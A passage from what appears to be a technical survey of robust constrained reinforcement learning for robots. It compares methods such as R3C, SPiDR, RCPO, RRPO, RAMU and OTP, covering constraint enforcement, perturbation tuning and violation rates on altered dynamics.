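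| Assumption | Role in the argument | Can the designer check it before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| The future cost changes smoothly with the state | Limits the effect of each prediction error | Only in the simulators |
| The mismatch is bounded | Keeps the exact penalty finite | Not its size, without data from the real machine |
| κ is large enough | Lets κv stand in for the exact penalty | No, since it depends on L and the mismatch |
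| Some policy meets the penalized budget | Gives the problem a solution | Yes, if training finds such a policy |

The smoothness assumption conflicts with the yes-or-no costs common in this field. When a joint passes its limit, the cost jumps from 0 to 1, and the expected future cost usually jumps with it. No finite L can bound a jump between states that are arbitrarily close together. A cost that rises gradually near the limit would avoid this problem.

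It is plausible that the mismatch is bounded, because a robot's positions and speeds are limited. But the guarantee depends on how large the mismatch is. The earlier policy had costs of 60, 90 and 130 in three simulators, an average of 93.3. If the real machine matches the third simulator, the penalties must add at least 36.7 to that average for the penalized cost to reach 130. The only way to find out that 36.7 is needed is to test on the real machine.

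As and colleagues support the use of κv with a second theorem. With high probability, they show,

largest D_W ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

Here ε limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the average of all the simulators and either the real dynamics or any one simulator. More comparison simulators shrink the last two terms but not C₂ε. The theorem also assumes a minimum amount of disagreement in every state, so a large enough κ could make up for C₂ε, but the designer would need to know ε to choose that κ.

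Several of these conditions fail for typical robot simulators:

- If the simulators are deterministic and their parameters vary continuously, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between one simulator and the average is generally infinite.
- A pole that hangs at rest stays at rest whatever its length, so the disagreement there can be zero. Adding random noise to the simulators could solve this problem and the previous one.
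- The constants grow with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot. Russel and colleagues' uncertainty set had the same limitation.

The second theorem therefore gives a reason to expect disagreement and mismatch to be related, but it doesn't provide a usable value of κ. In their conference slides, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which seems fair. They also checked it on six simulated tasks, where the average penalty was at least as large as the difference in cost between training and test environments. This is encouraging, but a designer can't repeat the check for a new machine without running a policy on it.

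Errors shared by all the simulators are the most serious problem. If none of them models a motor delay, their predictions for a transition may be nearly identical but all wrong. In that case v is close to zero, so raising κ hardly changes the penalty for that transition.

The example with the bold and careful actions shows a related difficulty. Its simulators are identical, but their outcomes are random, so v is still positive. It is about 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one, which makes the penalty slightly higher for the safer action. With κ = 20, the best policy under the penalized budget takes the bold action about half the time and has a real cost of 64.4, still above 59.4. The penalty acts only as a smaller budget here, because v contains no information about which action the simulators misjudge.

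Feasibility is easier to check, since the designer can look for a policy that meets the penalized budget. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because the training algorithm may be at fault. If none exists, the remaining options, according to As and colleagues, are a better simulator or careful learning on the real system. A very large κ can make the problem infeasible by itself, and so can wide randomization, because it increases disagreement everywhere.

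Han and Feng argue that SPiDR becomes too cautious when the ranges are wide. They tested wide ranges on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with a cost budget of 10. Under domain randomization, the robot's cost rose from 9.6 in training to 35.9 in the test environments. With SPiDR, the test cost was 11.2, so the penalty prevented most of the excess but not all of it.

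### Disagreement compared with a worst-case search

R3C and SPiDR both compare several possible next states. R3C uses the cost critic to find the most costly one, while SPiDR measures only how far apart they are. The table shows two situations with four simulators each. The first simulator in each situation is the nominal one, γ is 0.99 and κ is 2.

| Situation | v | Future cost at the four next states | Added by R3C | Added by SPiDR |
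|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators disagree about something harmless | 0.025 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Simulators differ slightly near a tipping point | 0.0001 | 10, 10, 10, 50 | 39.6 | 0.0002 |

In the first situation SPiDR adds an unnecessary penalty, and in the second it almost entirely misses a danger that R3C detects. But R3C misses the danger if its critic hasn't learned that the fourth state is costly, whereas SPiDR's penalty doesn't depend on the critic or the current policy. SPiDR also takes the reward and cost from the same simulated episode, so it never pairs one simulator's reward with another's cost, as R3C can.

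In theory, a penalty can also guarantee protection against the worst plausible model. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) study a robot that continues to learn after deployment. They build a set of plausible models from data and prove that a cost with an uncertainty penalty is at least as high as the cost under the worst model in the set, so they don't have to search for that model. The result requires the set to contain the true dynamics with high probability, which they can arrange because they collect data on the real system. Their penalty is proportional to the model's uncertainty, not its square.

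Wendl and colleagues give an explicit formula for the weight:

weight = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × β/σ

Here m is the number of state coordinates, β sets the width of the plausible set, σ is the standard deviation of the system's noise, and C is an upper bound on the cost per step. With C = β = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 18 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 5,190. An uncertainty of only 0.01 would then add about 52 to the cost of a single step, compared with 1 for an actual violation. A weight that large would rule out almost any useful behaviour, which helps explain why SPiDR leaves κ for the designer to tune.

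## Enforcing the constraint while the policy learns

A critic estimates a policy's cost, and a separate rule must use that estimate to change the policy so that its cost stays within the budget. Most critics can work with several such rules, as in SPiDR. The rules used in experiments penalize cost, switch between improving reward and reducing cost, or limit how far the policy moves in one update.

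### A multiplier driven by the worst case

R3C and RC use a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the worst-case cost. Mankowitz and colleagues update it as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(sup over p in 𝒫 of J_c(π, p) − d))

Here α is a step size, and the robust cost critic supplies the estimate of the supremum.

Mankowitz and colleagues recorded λ while training four DMPO policies on the walker task with altered thigh lengths. λ quickly fell to zero under plain constrained training and under R, which is robust only in reward, but stayed positive and fluctuated under R3C and RC.

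A multiplier λ of zero means the policy meets the budget without any penalty. The training signal r − λc is then just r, so nothing discourages a gait that would break the speed limit on a different walker. Both policies with λ at zero met the constraint in the nominal environment but did poorly on held-out thigh lengths.

R3C and RC also met the constraint in the nominal environment. But their multipliers respond to the estimated cost in the other simulators as well, which can stay near or above the budget while the measured cost is below it. The fluctuations probably have a similar cause. When λ is zero, the estimate can vary below the budget without changing λ, but a multiplier that is holding the estimate at the budget changes with every error in the critic.

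A designer can look for both patterns during training. If λ is zero, the constraint has no effect. If λ stays positive while measured costs are far below the budget, as they were here, the policy may be too cautious. However, this evidence comes from one task.

### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, which Queeney and colleagues also tested, has no multiplier and switches between improving reward and reducing cost. The table compares the two rules on the same three cost estimates, with a budget of 100, α = 0.01 and λ starting at zero.

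| Estimated worst-case cost | λ after its update | Next policy update with the multiplier | Next policy update with CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.30 | improve r − 0.30c | reduce cost |
| 110 | 0.40 | improve r − 0.40c | reduce cost |
| 99 | 0.39 | improve r − 0.39c | improve reward |

The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it still penalizes cost after the estimate has dropped to 99. CRPO ignores cost as soon as the estimate is within the budget. It doesn't require tuning a step size or starting value for λ, and it reacts immediately to a violation. But near the budget it can alternate between increasing reward and reducing cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that this alternation makes it hard to track the best safe policy found so far.

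### Limiting each policy update

A large policy update is riskier with robust critics because the worst-case model depends on the policy. A short thigh may be the worst case for the current gait, and a long one for the next. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, object that R3C and Russel and colleagues' algorithm combine worst-case values with ordinary policy updates, which do not guarantee a better worst case. Their own algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), makes each update in two steps:

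1. Find the transition model with the lowest return for the current policy. Using episodes from that model, find the policy change that most improves return, while keeping the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old policy below a limit δ.
2. Find the model with the highest cost for the current policy. Using episodes from that model, move the result of step 1 to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget.

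The older Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) improves the policy and enforces the constraint in a single optimization problem, which may have no solution if the current policy already violates the constraint. RCPO's separate second step avoids this. Because RCPO runs whole episodes in the worst-case models, it can detect gradual failures that R3C's one-step branches miss.

Sun and colleagues prove a bound for every update. They constrain a utility that must stay above a threshold, but in terms of cost the bound is

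new worst-case cost ≤ d + ε + M/(1 − γ) × (3L + 2γA/(1 − γ)) × √(δ/2)

provided that the old policy met the budget. Here ε is the error in finding the worst-case model, and M is the largest ratio between how often two models in the set lead the policy to the same state. A measures how much the new policy's choice of actions changes the expected cost in any one state, and L is the square root of the number of actions divided by (1 − γ)². A similar bound limits how much worst-case return an update can lose, but it does not guarantee an improvement.

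The bound is too loose to certify that a robot is safe. With γ = 0.99, two actions, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the term with L alone allows an excess of about 300,000, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if the cost per step is at most 1. Reducing that term to 1 would require a δ of about 10⁻¹³. With continuous actions, L is infinite. The proof also assumes that episodes can start in any state, which keeps M finite. The practical lesson is that smaller updates reduce the risk of a violation.

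For neural networks, Sun and colleagues replace both steps with a single formula. Let g and h be the gradients of worst-case return and worst-case cost with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Let b be the current worst-case cost minus the budget, and H the matrix that describes how fast the divergence grows as θ changes. The update is

θ_new = θ + ηH⁻¹g − max(0, (ηhᵀH⁻¹g + b)/(hᵀH⁻¹h)) × H⁻¹h

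with η = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)). The paper defines h as the gradient of utility, and with that definition the sign of h should be reversed.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.02, g = (3, 4) and h = (0, 10). The worst-case cost is 99 and the budget is 100. The reward step is (0.12, 0.16), which would raise return by 1.0 and cost by 1.6. The correction subtracts 0.06 from the second component, so return rises by 0.76 and cost rises only to 100. Both predictions assume that return and cost change linearly, so the real cost can still exceed 100.

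RCPO's experiments used three small tasks with finitely many states and one continuous task, Point Gather, in which an agent collects green apples and must limit how many red fruit it picks up. The experiments on the small tasks compared RCPO with PCPO, which is constrained but not robust, and robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint. Each method was run five times.

| Task | Constraint threshold | Result |
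|---|---|---|
| Gambling on coin tosses | 2.5 | only RCPO met it throughout training |
| Moving along a chain of 40 nodes | 6 | all three methods met it |
| Crossing a slippery 4 × 4 frozen lake | 0.7 | only RCPO met it |
| Point Gather, with Gaussian noise in testing | 0.1 | RCPO met it and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO |

The gambling and frozen-lake results support the robust constraint, but the worst case in both comes from the same uncertainty set that RCPO used in training. Point Gather is the only test with a continuous state, and Sun and colleagues do not give the size of the noise. Random noise is also a different kind of change from a longer leg or a heavier torso. None of the four tests includes R3C or domain randomization, so they do not show whether limiting the policy update works better than using a multiplier with an equally robust critic.

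### When no price gives the best policy

The multiplier has a theoretical weakness in robust problems. Under a single transition model, return and cost are both linear in the discounted time that a policy spends on each state and action. The achievable combinations of return and cost therefore form a convex set, and for any budget, some multiplier λ makes the best combination within that budget optimal for the Lagrangian. Strong duality then holds, meaning that the Lagrangian and the original problem have the same optimal value. With an uncertainty set, the worst model can change with the policy and can differ between return and cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* explains that the two searches for a worst case then cannot be merged into one adversary. The boundary of achievable combinations can curve inwards, and no λ makes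 a policy in the inward curve optimal for the Lagrangian.

Ma and colleagues prove this with a two-state example, which can be read as a machine that alternates between work and rest. It earns 1 for each step of work and must also rest for a minimum amount of time. At each working step, the policy can try to stop the machine for one step, which succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case for return is 75%, because the machine rests often, and the worst case for the rest requirement is 25%. In their numerical illustration, Ma and colleagues require more rest than any policy can achieve, but the problem also appears at a reachable requirement. With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted rest of 0.10, their formulas give:

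| How often the policy tries to stop | Worst-case return | Worst-case rest |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 |
| 42% of working steps | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The 42% policy is the best that meets the requirement, but no multiplier selects it. When the multiplier, which is the value given to each unit of rest, is below 2.45, never stopping maximises the Lagrangian but breaks the requirement. Above 2.45, always trying maximises it but gives up return unnecessarily. The Lagrangian's optimal value is 1.75, while the true optimal value is 1.73.

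The gap is small here, and choosing between two policies at random before each episode would close it. If the machine always tries to stop in 45% of episodes and never tries in the rest, it meets the requirement with a return of 1.75. Ma and colleagues also note that a duality gap does not by itself prevent a multiplier method from converging to the best policy. The example therefore shows that a guarantee does not hold, but it does not show that R3C fails on robots.

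### A switching rule that remembers its best policy

Ma and colleagues avoid the multiplier with Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). It works on the original constrained problem, known as the primal problem, and adds a target d₀ for the worst-case return. At each iteration it evaluates the worst-case return and cost, then does one of three things:

- If the policy meets both the cost budget and the target within a tolerance, RRPO saves the policy and sets d₀ to its return.
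- If the cost is too high, it updates the policy to reduce worst-case cost.
- If only the return is too low, it updates the policy to raise worst-case return.

The saved policy is the final output, so later oscillations cannot replace it with a worse one. As printed, the first case leaves the policy unchanged, which would stop further progress. A working implementation presumably also takes a reward step in that case.

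RRPO's convergence theorem applies to finite state spaces and includes an error term that does not shrink with more training. Ma and colleagues added this term after a discussion with reviewers exposed a mistake in the first version. The error is proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between any two of its models. Two deterministic simulators that predict different next states are at the maximum distance of 1, however similar their predictions. At γ = 0.99, the error term is the diameter multiplied by 40,000 and another constant, so the theorem gives no useful assurance for deterministic robot simulators. The theorem's tolerance on the constraint has the same problem.

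Each experiment used three seeds. In a 4 × 6 gridworld, the policies trained without random slips and were tested with 20% of moves slipping. Ordinary CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to obstacles, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the constraint allowed a speed above 0.06 on only a few steps. Both methods met this limit under normal gravity, but when gravity rose by 20%, RRPO's cost was much lower than CRPO's. CRPO used ordinary critics in both tests, so RRPO's gains could come entirely from its robust critics rather than its switching rule.

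A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, isolates the rule better because every method used robust values. The constraint limited energy use, measured by the squared size of the actions. A robust method without a constraint earned the most reward but used too much energy. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more than a robust multiplier method, but the multiplier method was tested with only one step size and starting value, and better tuning might narrow the difference. The reward of RRPO's final policies also varied much less than that of CRPO with robust critics. Ma and colleagues attribute part of CRPO's variance to drawing its final policy at random from those found during training.

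*Optimistic Policy Learning* replaces the multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only when the policy breaks the constraint. If the penalty is large enough, the adversary tries to cause a violation whenever it can and otherwise tries to lower the reward. Policies trained this way, with penalty weights of 30 and 50, stayed within their cost limits on a cartpole and a pendulum under adversarial disturbances. The comparison method ignored the constraint, so these tests do not show whether a fixed penalty works better than an adjustable one.

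### Limiting the largest cost in an episode

Changing the constraint may suit the machine better than changing how the limit on total cost is enforced. Suppose one episode has a cost of 0.1 on each of 100 steps and another has a single cost of 5. A budget of 8 on total cost rejects the first episode and accepts the second. A limit of 1 on peak cost accepts the first and rejects the second, which is preferable if the cost of 5 comes from a hard collision.

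Mukhopadhyay and colleagues train a peak-cost critic with the target

peak target = (1 − γ)c + γ × max(c, expected peak value of the next state)

This target uses a maximum where an ordinary cost target uses a sum, so small costs do not add up. But it still averages over random outcomes. If the next state has a 10% chance of leading to a cost of 5, its expected peak cost is about 0.5, which is within a limit of 1. Discounting also makes a distant peak count for less.

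Their proof that peak-cost problems can have a duality gap, even with a single transition model, also shows that a policy can meet a limit on the expected peak while exceeding it in most episodes. At each step, a policy can end the episode for a reward of 4 at no cost, or continue for a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5. The limit on the expected peak is 0.4. Among policies that continue with a fixed probability, the best uses 80%, which gives an expected peak of exactly 0.4, but the peak is 0.5 in 80% of episodes. This policy's return is 25.7, while the Lagrangian's optimal value is 64.8, so the gap is far larger than in the work-and-rest example.

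Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore also replace the multiplier with a form of switching. They minimize whichever is larger, the worst-case loss of reward divided by a constant β or the amount by which the worst-case peak cost exceeds its limit. The update reduces the peak cost when the excess is larger and improves reward otherwise. With a loss of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, setting β to 10,000 ensures that an exact solution exceeds the limit by at most 0.01.

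The experiments varied gravity at random. On the cartpole, the standard deviation of the change was 0.5 in training and 2.0 in testing. The robust policy had a peak cost of zero. But a policy trained with the same switching rule under unchanged gravity also stayed within the limit, so varying gravity in training was not necessary for safety in this test. The limit was also fairly loose. The cart was supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the peak limit of 2 let it move twice as far.

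On HalfCheetah, the gravity perturbation was weaker in testing (σ = 1.5) than in training (σ = 2.0). Less than 1% of test draws would differ from normal gravity by more than 4, compared with about 5% of training draws. The robust policy kept its peak cost below the limit of 0.1 and earned the highest reward under altered gravity, although it had earned less than some other methods during training. This shows that the policy can handle random gravity within the range it was trained on, but not how it would perform under stronger changes or a different kind of change, such as a heavier torso.

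The comparison policies were never trained under varied gravity. Adding a comparison policy trained with the same gravity changes but an ordinary critic would separate the effect of the robust critic from that of domain randomization.

The cost in this test also depends only on the policy's torques. It is zero up to a torque of 0.5 and equals the excess above that, so limiting the peak cost to 0.1 limits the torque to 0.6. A designer could guarantee that torque limit under any gravity by capping the motor commands. A limit on joint speed or contact force would be a harder test, because the same torque can produce a different speed or force when the dynamics change.

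## Choosing how strong the perturbations should be

Robust training prepares a policy only for the changes it includes, so the designer has to decide how large those changes should be. In R3C, the designer chooses how far apart to set the simulators; in OTP and RAMU, the size of the shifts; in adversarial training, the adversary's intervention rate; and in SPiDR, κ. The policy is unsafe on altered machines if the setting is too weak, but a setting that is too strong makes the policy overly conservative or the budget impossible to meet.

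Adding transition models to 𝒫 cannot lower a given policy's highest cost over the set or raise its lowest return. A larger set therefore never makes more policies acceptable, and it may leave none.

On a particular altered robot, a little robustness can improve both safety and reward, because a policy trained without perturbations may fall over when the torso gets longer. Past some point, extra caution causes a net loss of reward.

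### Which simulators to include

Mankowitz and colleagues use three-value training sets that differ greatly in width. The longest torso is 13% longer than the nominal one, the longest shin is 2.8 times the nominal length, and the heaviest pole has five times the nominal mass. These changes are not directly comparable, since a slightly longer torso may disturb walking more than a much heavier pole disturbs a swing-up. It is more useful to measure how much the constraint cost of a plain constrained policy rises in each candidate simulator.

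Most of the evidence on choosing the values comes from the earlier, reward-only study by Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues. The number of values made little difference, but their position mattered. In two tasks, the team kept two training values fixed and changed only the largest.

| Task | Fixed values | Largest value | Test values | Reward of the robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.5, 1.4 | 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | near optimal when the largest value was close to the test values, lower at 3.5 |
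| Swinging up a pendulum | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | rose as the largest value approached the test values |

The cartpole values are pole lengths in metres. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pendulum values are lengths or masses.

Including the 3.5-metre pole in the set probably fitted the policy to poles far longer than any in the test, but the policy still did much better than the ordinary one. If the most extreme simulator usually supplies the minimum in the target, it largely determines what the policy learns, and simulators between the extremes add little. This may explain why larger sets did not help.

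The team also changed which of the three values served as the nominal environment. They had used the smallest, and switching to the middle or largest value brought the nominal environment closer to the test values and improved the ordinary policy. The ordinary and robust policies then performed about equally well on the cartpole, but on the pendulum the robust policy kept a large advantage when the middle value was nominal. A designer who expects a robot to carry loads could get some protection just by training on a loaded robot.

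### When the policy becomes too cautious

The walker trained with thigh lengths of 0.225, 0.20 and 0.17 is the clearest case of excess caution under a safety constraint. With DMPO, both R3C and RC kept the cost far below the budget of 0.1 and also met the constraint on held-out lengths. Mankowitz and colleagues conclude that the robust variants may find overly conservative solutions.

Removing the robust constraint would not have helped, because the policies without it did poorly on held-out lengths. A narrower set, such as one with a shortest thigh of 0.185, might have kept the policy safe while making it less cautious. The team did not report varying the set in this task.

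Unused budget is a problem only if a faster gait within the limit would earn more reward. It can have two causes. The shortest thigh may require a careful gait, which then has a low cost on longer thighs, or the critic may overestimate the cost, for example because it combines the worst simulators from different steps. Running the finished policy for full episodes with a thigh of 0.17 would help show which cause applies. A measured cost near 0.1 would mean that this training set requires the careful gait, while a much lower cost would suggest that the critic overestimates the cost.

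R3C's average overshoot across the held-out values of all six tasks was still above zero, so the same method can be too cautious for one change and not cautious enough for another.

Averaging over the simulators is another way to reduce caution. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest their soft-robust variant for designers who expect fairly small changes. In the cartpole tests, the variant performed worse when slider damping and pole mass changed by large amounts.

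### Shift size and risk measure

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU with average shifts of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the running walker and the running quadruped. Larger shifts made the policies safer but reduced their reward. They chose 10% because it gave strong constraint satisfaction without meaningfully reducing reward.

They also compared two risk measures at that shift size. The table shows these results and those for two adversary rates, which Queeney and colleagues tested on the same five tasks. Reward and cost are relative to plain constrained training, which had a safe share of 51%.

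| Setting | Safe share | Normalized reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMU, plain mean | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform with η = 0.75 | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

In RAMU, using random shifts and taking a plain mean of the targets raised the safe share by 23 points. Weighting the worst targets more heavily added another 6 without reducing the average reward, so RAMU had probably not reached the point where more pessimism lowers the reward.

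RAMU's two settings, η and the shift size, partly substitute for each other. When the critic is linear in the shift, the exact Wang transform adds pessimism proportional to their product, so doubling either has the same effect.

With only five samples, η has less effect. The weighted target can't exceed the highest of the five, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean if the targets are normally distributed. Doubling η from 0.75 to 1.5 increases the added pessimism from about 0.54 to 0.91 standard deviations, a factor of only 1.7. A designer who needs much more caution should therefore increase the shifts or draw more samples. Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from more samples, but that may not hold at a higher η.

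For OTP, Queeney and colleagues report results only for shifts of 2%. They warn that the designer must choose the distance function and radius without making the policy too conservative. The radius is the square of the shift size, so going from 2% to 4% raises it from 0.0004 to 0.0016. At 2%, OTP already reduced reward in the nominal environment in most cases. Without results for other shift sizes, it is unclear whether 1% would have been almost as safe or whether 4% would have prevented more failures.

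The right shift size may also depend on how the algorithm enforces the constraint. With the same 2% shifts, OTP had a safe share of 87% with CRPO and 92% with a Lagrange multiplier. Most of the difference came from the walking quadruped. A team that changes the enforcement rule should recheck the shift size.

### The adversary's intervention rate

Raising the adversary's rate from 5% to 10% increased the safe share from 82% to 88% but cut the normalized reward from 1.05 to 0.95. At 10%, adversarial training was the only robust method in the comparison with a lower reward than plain constrained training.

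One reason may be that violations caused by the adversary use up the cost budget. If each intervention causes one violation, the policy has about 50 of its 100 allowed violations left when the adversary intervenes 5% of the time, and none left at 10%. Doubling the rate therefore exposes the policy to more disturbances and also tightens its budget.

Tuning the rate separately for each task would probably give a better trade-off between safety and reward than either value in the table. At 5%, the adversary already made both quadruped tasks safe, but it reduced reward in the two running tasks. The same rate did not make the cartpole consistently safe. A lower rate might have been enough for the running quadruped, while the cartpole may have needed a higher one. Interference through the cart's motor may instead prepare the policy poorly for a longer pole, in which case no rate would help much.

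### SPiDR's pessimism weight and comparison simulators

As and colleagues choose κ empirically. A large κ makes the budget harder to meet and can keep the policy away from states that are safe and rewarding in reality but uncertain in simulation.

A designer can narrow the search by starting with κ = 0, which is ordinary domain randomization. Suppose the resulting policy has an average cost of 95 in the training simulators and 130 in a separate validation simulator, and its disagreement v adds up to 25 over an episode. The penalties need to cover the gap of 35, so κ should be at least 35/25 = 1.4. A policy retrained with this κ will visit different states, so the designer has to measure the gap again and may need to adjust κ.

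Feasibility sets an upper limit on κ. If even the most predictable way of doing the task has a total disagreement of 20, any κ above 5 produces penalties of more than 100, which use up the whole budget even if the policy commits no violations. The useful range in this example is therefore about 1.4 to 5.

These limits change with the randomization ranges. Because v grows with the square of the disagreement, doubling every range can make the penalty about four times as large at the same κ. A designer who widens the ranges should therefore tune κ again.

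The number of comparison simulators, n, was easier to choose. As and colleagues tried powers of two from 1 to 128 on a walking two-legged robot, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. With n of 8 or more, cost stayed within budget in all three tasks, and increasing n had little effect on reward. Up to n = 32, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization. In a cartpole task that used camera images, SPiDR increased training time from about 30 minutes to 33.

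Very small values of n weaken the penalty. With only one comparison simulator, there is no variation to measure, so v is zero. If the variance formula divides by n, the average v is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which is 50% for two simulators, 88% for eight and 97% for 32. Using few simulators therefore acts partly like lowering κ, and using more than eight changes the average penalty little. Eight seems a reasonable starting point, although a designer who keeps κ close to its minimum may need more.

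### Tuning on separate validation dynamics

Performance in the nominal environment does not show which perturbation strength is safest when the dynamics change, so a designer has to compare strengths on altered dynamics. The dynamics used for tuning must be separate from those used for the final test. Otherwise the final score will be too high, because the designer will have chosen the strength that happened to do best on that test.

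Suppose ten settings all have a true safe share of 75%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten measurements will then be about 81%. This spurious gain of 6 points is as large as the measured benefit of RAMU's Wang transform over the plain mean.

Queeney and Benosman compared RAMU's shift sizes on altered versions of two tasks that also count towards their main results. Choosing a size this way probably biases those results only slightly, because they tried just four values and the trend was clear. The bias could be much larger for a team that tries dozens of settings. The 2019 experiments on moving the largest training value raise a related concern, because the best sets had values close to the test values, which a designer would not normally know.

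The designer should divide the altered environments into training, validation and test groups before training anything, and use the test group only once. The validation environments should be about as difficult as those expected in deployment. If a walker trains on torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34, validating within that range would favour perturbations that are too weak to prepare it for a torso of 0.50.

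Assigning alternate lengths to validation and test avoids this problem, but neighbouring lengths are so similar that the test is a weak check of how the policy handles unexpected changes. A stricter design is to tune on one physical property, such as thigh length, and test on another, such as torso length. The validation group can also include an effect that the training simulators lack, such as a motor delay.

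Testing a different property matters because more randomization of the wrong property may not help. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, domain randomization had a safe share of 76% when it varied the property that changed and 55% when it varied the wrong one. In the cartpole task, randomizing the wrong property produced more violations than plain constrained training.

If a policy does badly in validation, the designer should find the cause before increasing the perturbations, because stronger perturbations make some problems worse. The checks below use only the training and validation groups.

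| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps growing, or CRPO hardly ever updates for reward | No policy can meet the budget over the whole set, or the critic overestimates cost | Train a policy only to minimize the worst-case cost. If its measured cost in full episodes is still over budget, try a narrower set or a smaller κ. If the measured cost is within budget but the critic's estimate is not, correct the critic first. |
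| Cost is far under budget in every environment | The perturbations are too strong, or the worst-case estimate is too high | Run full episodes in the most extreme training simulator and compare the measured cost with the critic's estimate. Then weaken the perturbations one step at a time and see whether reward rises while validation cost stays within budget. |
| The policy is safe in the training simulators but unsafe on held-out values of the same property | The training range is too narrow, or averaging hides a costly simulator | Plot cost against the altered property. If cost crosses the budget only outside the trained range, widen the range. If it crosses inside the range, give more weight to the worst simulators. |
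| The policy fails when an untrained property changes | The perturbations do not resemble the change | Vary one property at a time in validation. Add the harmful property to training, or try generic shifts, and keep a different property for the final test. |

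## How much each method reduces violations on held-out dynamics

Most of the robust methods produced fewer violations on altered dynamics than plain constrained training when their inventors tested them. The size of the reduction is harder to establish because the main experiments use different baselines and measures of safety. Of these experiments, only those by Queeney and co-authors compare a worst-case method, domain randomization and plain constrained training in the same test.

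### Worst-case critics in six tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues tested R3C and its variants on the 55 held-out values, most of them outside the trained range. The table shows averages over all six tasks. Overshoot is the average cost per step above the budget. The overshoots have three decimals because they are calculated from the difference between return and penalized return.

| Training | Reward critic | Cost critic | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
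|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (plain constrained) | nominal | nominal | 673 | 0.182 | 599 | 0.187 |
| R | worst case | nominal | 708 | 0.166 | 686 | 0.187 |
| RC | nominal | worst case | 684 | 0.106 | 674 | 0.118 |
| R3C | worst case | worst case | 734 | 0.099 | 752 | 0.100 |
| SR3C | average | average or worst case | 723 | 0.122 | – | – |

R3C cut the overshoot by 45% with D4PG and by 47% with DMPO, and it also earned more reward than plain constrained training.

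The first four rows separate the effects of the two critics. Making the cost critic worst-case lowered the overshoot by 0.067 to 0.087 with either reward critic. Making the reward critic worst-case lowered it by at most 0.019, and by almost nothing when paired with DMPO's nominal cost critic. The reduction in violations therefore comes mainly from the robust constraint. Method R trained on the same three simulators as R3C, so having the extra simulators was not enough to prevent violations unless the cost critic also used them.

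Adding the robust constraint raised the average return on the held-out dynamics by 11 to 75 points. This may be because a careful policy falls less often on an altered body, which would offset the reward it loses by moving more slowly.

Even so, R3C exceeded the budget on average. For a walker with a budget of 0.1, an overshoot of 0.10 means breaking the speed limit on a fifth of all steps, twice the permitted share. The overshoot probably varied between tasks. With altered thigh lengths, the DMPO version of R3C stayed well below its budget, so if all six tasks count equally and that one contributed nothing, the other five had an average overshoot of about 0.12. The quadruped's budget is 0.7, so its overshoot cannot exceed 0.3, and even violating the constraint on every step would add only 0.05 to the six-task average.

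The statistical strength of the result is uncertain because the table does not define the margins, about 0.04 to 0.05, that the paper gives for each overshoot. R3C's improvement with D4PG is only 1.15 times the standard error of the difference if the margins are standard errors, and about 2.6 times if they are standard deviations over the five seeds. The similar result with DMPO makes chance a less likely explanation, although both algorithms were tested on the same tasks and held-out values.

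SR3C's overshoot of 0.122 was close to R3C's, but it is unclear whether SR3C averaged the costs or took the worst one. Mankowitz and colleagues did not test domain randomization, so their experiments show how much R3C improves on plain constrained training, but not whether randomizing over the same three simulators would do as well.

### Six robust variants in the same test environments

Queeney and co-authors include that baseline in their experiments, but they test OTP and RAMU instead of R3C. Every method uses the same CRPO rule for enforcing the constraint, policy updates and five tasks. Reward and cost are again relative to plain constrained training. The fourth column shows the percentage of the plain policies' failures that each method removed. For example, plain training failed in 49% of cases and OTP in 13%, a reduction of 73%.

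| Method | Extra requirement in training | Safe share | Failures removed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain constrained training | none | 51% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, wrong property | altered simulators | 55% | 8% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomization, right property | altered simulators | 76% | 51% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | none | 80% | 59% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | adversary acting on the robot | 82% | 63% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
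| OTP | none | 87% | 73% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | adversary acting on the robot | 88% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

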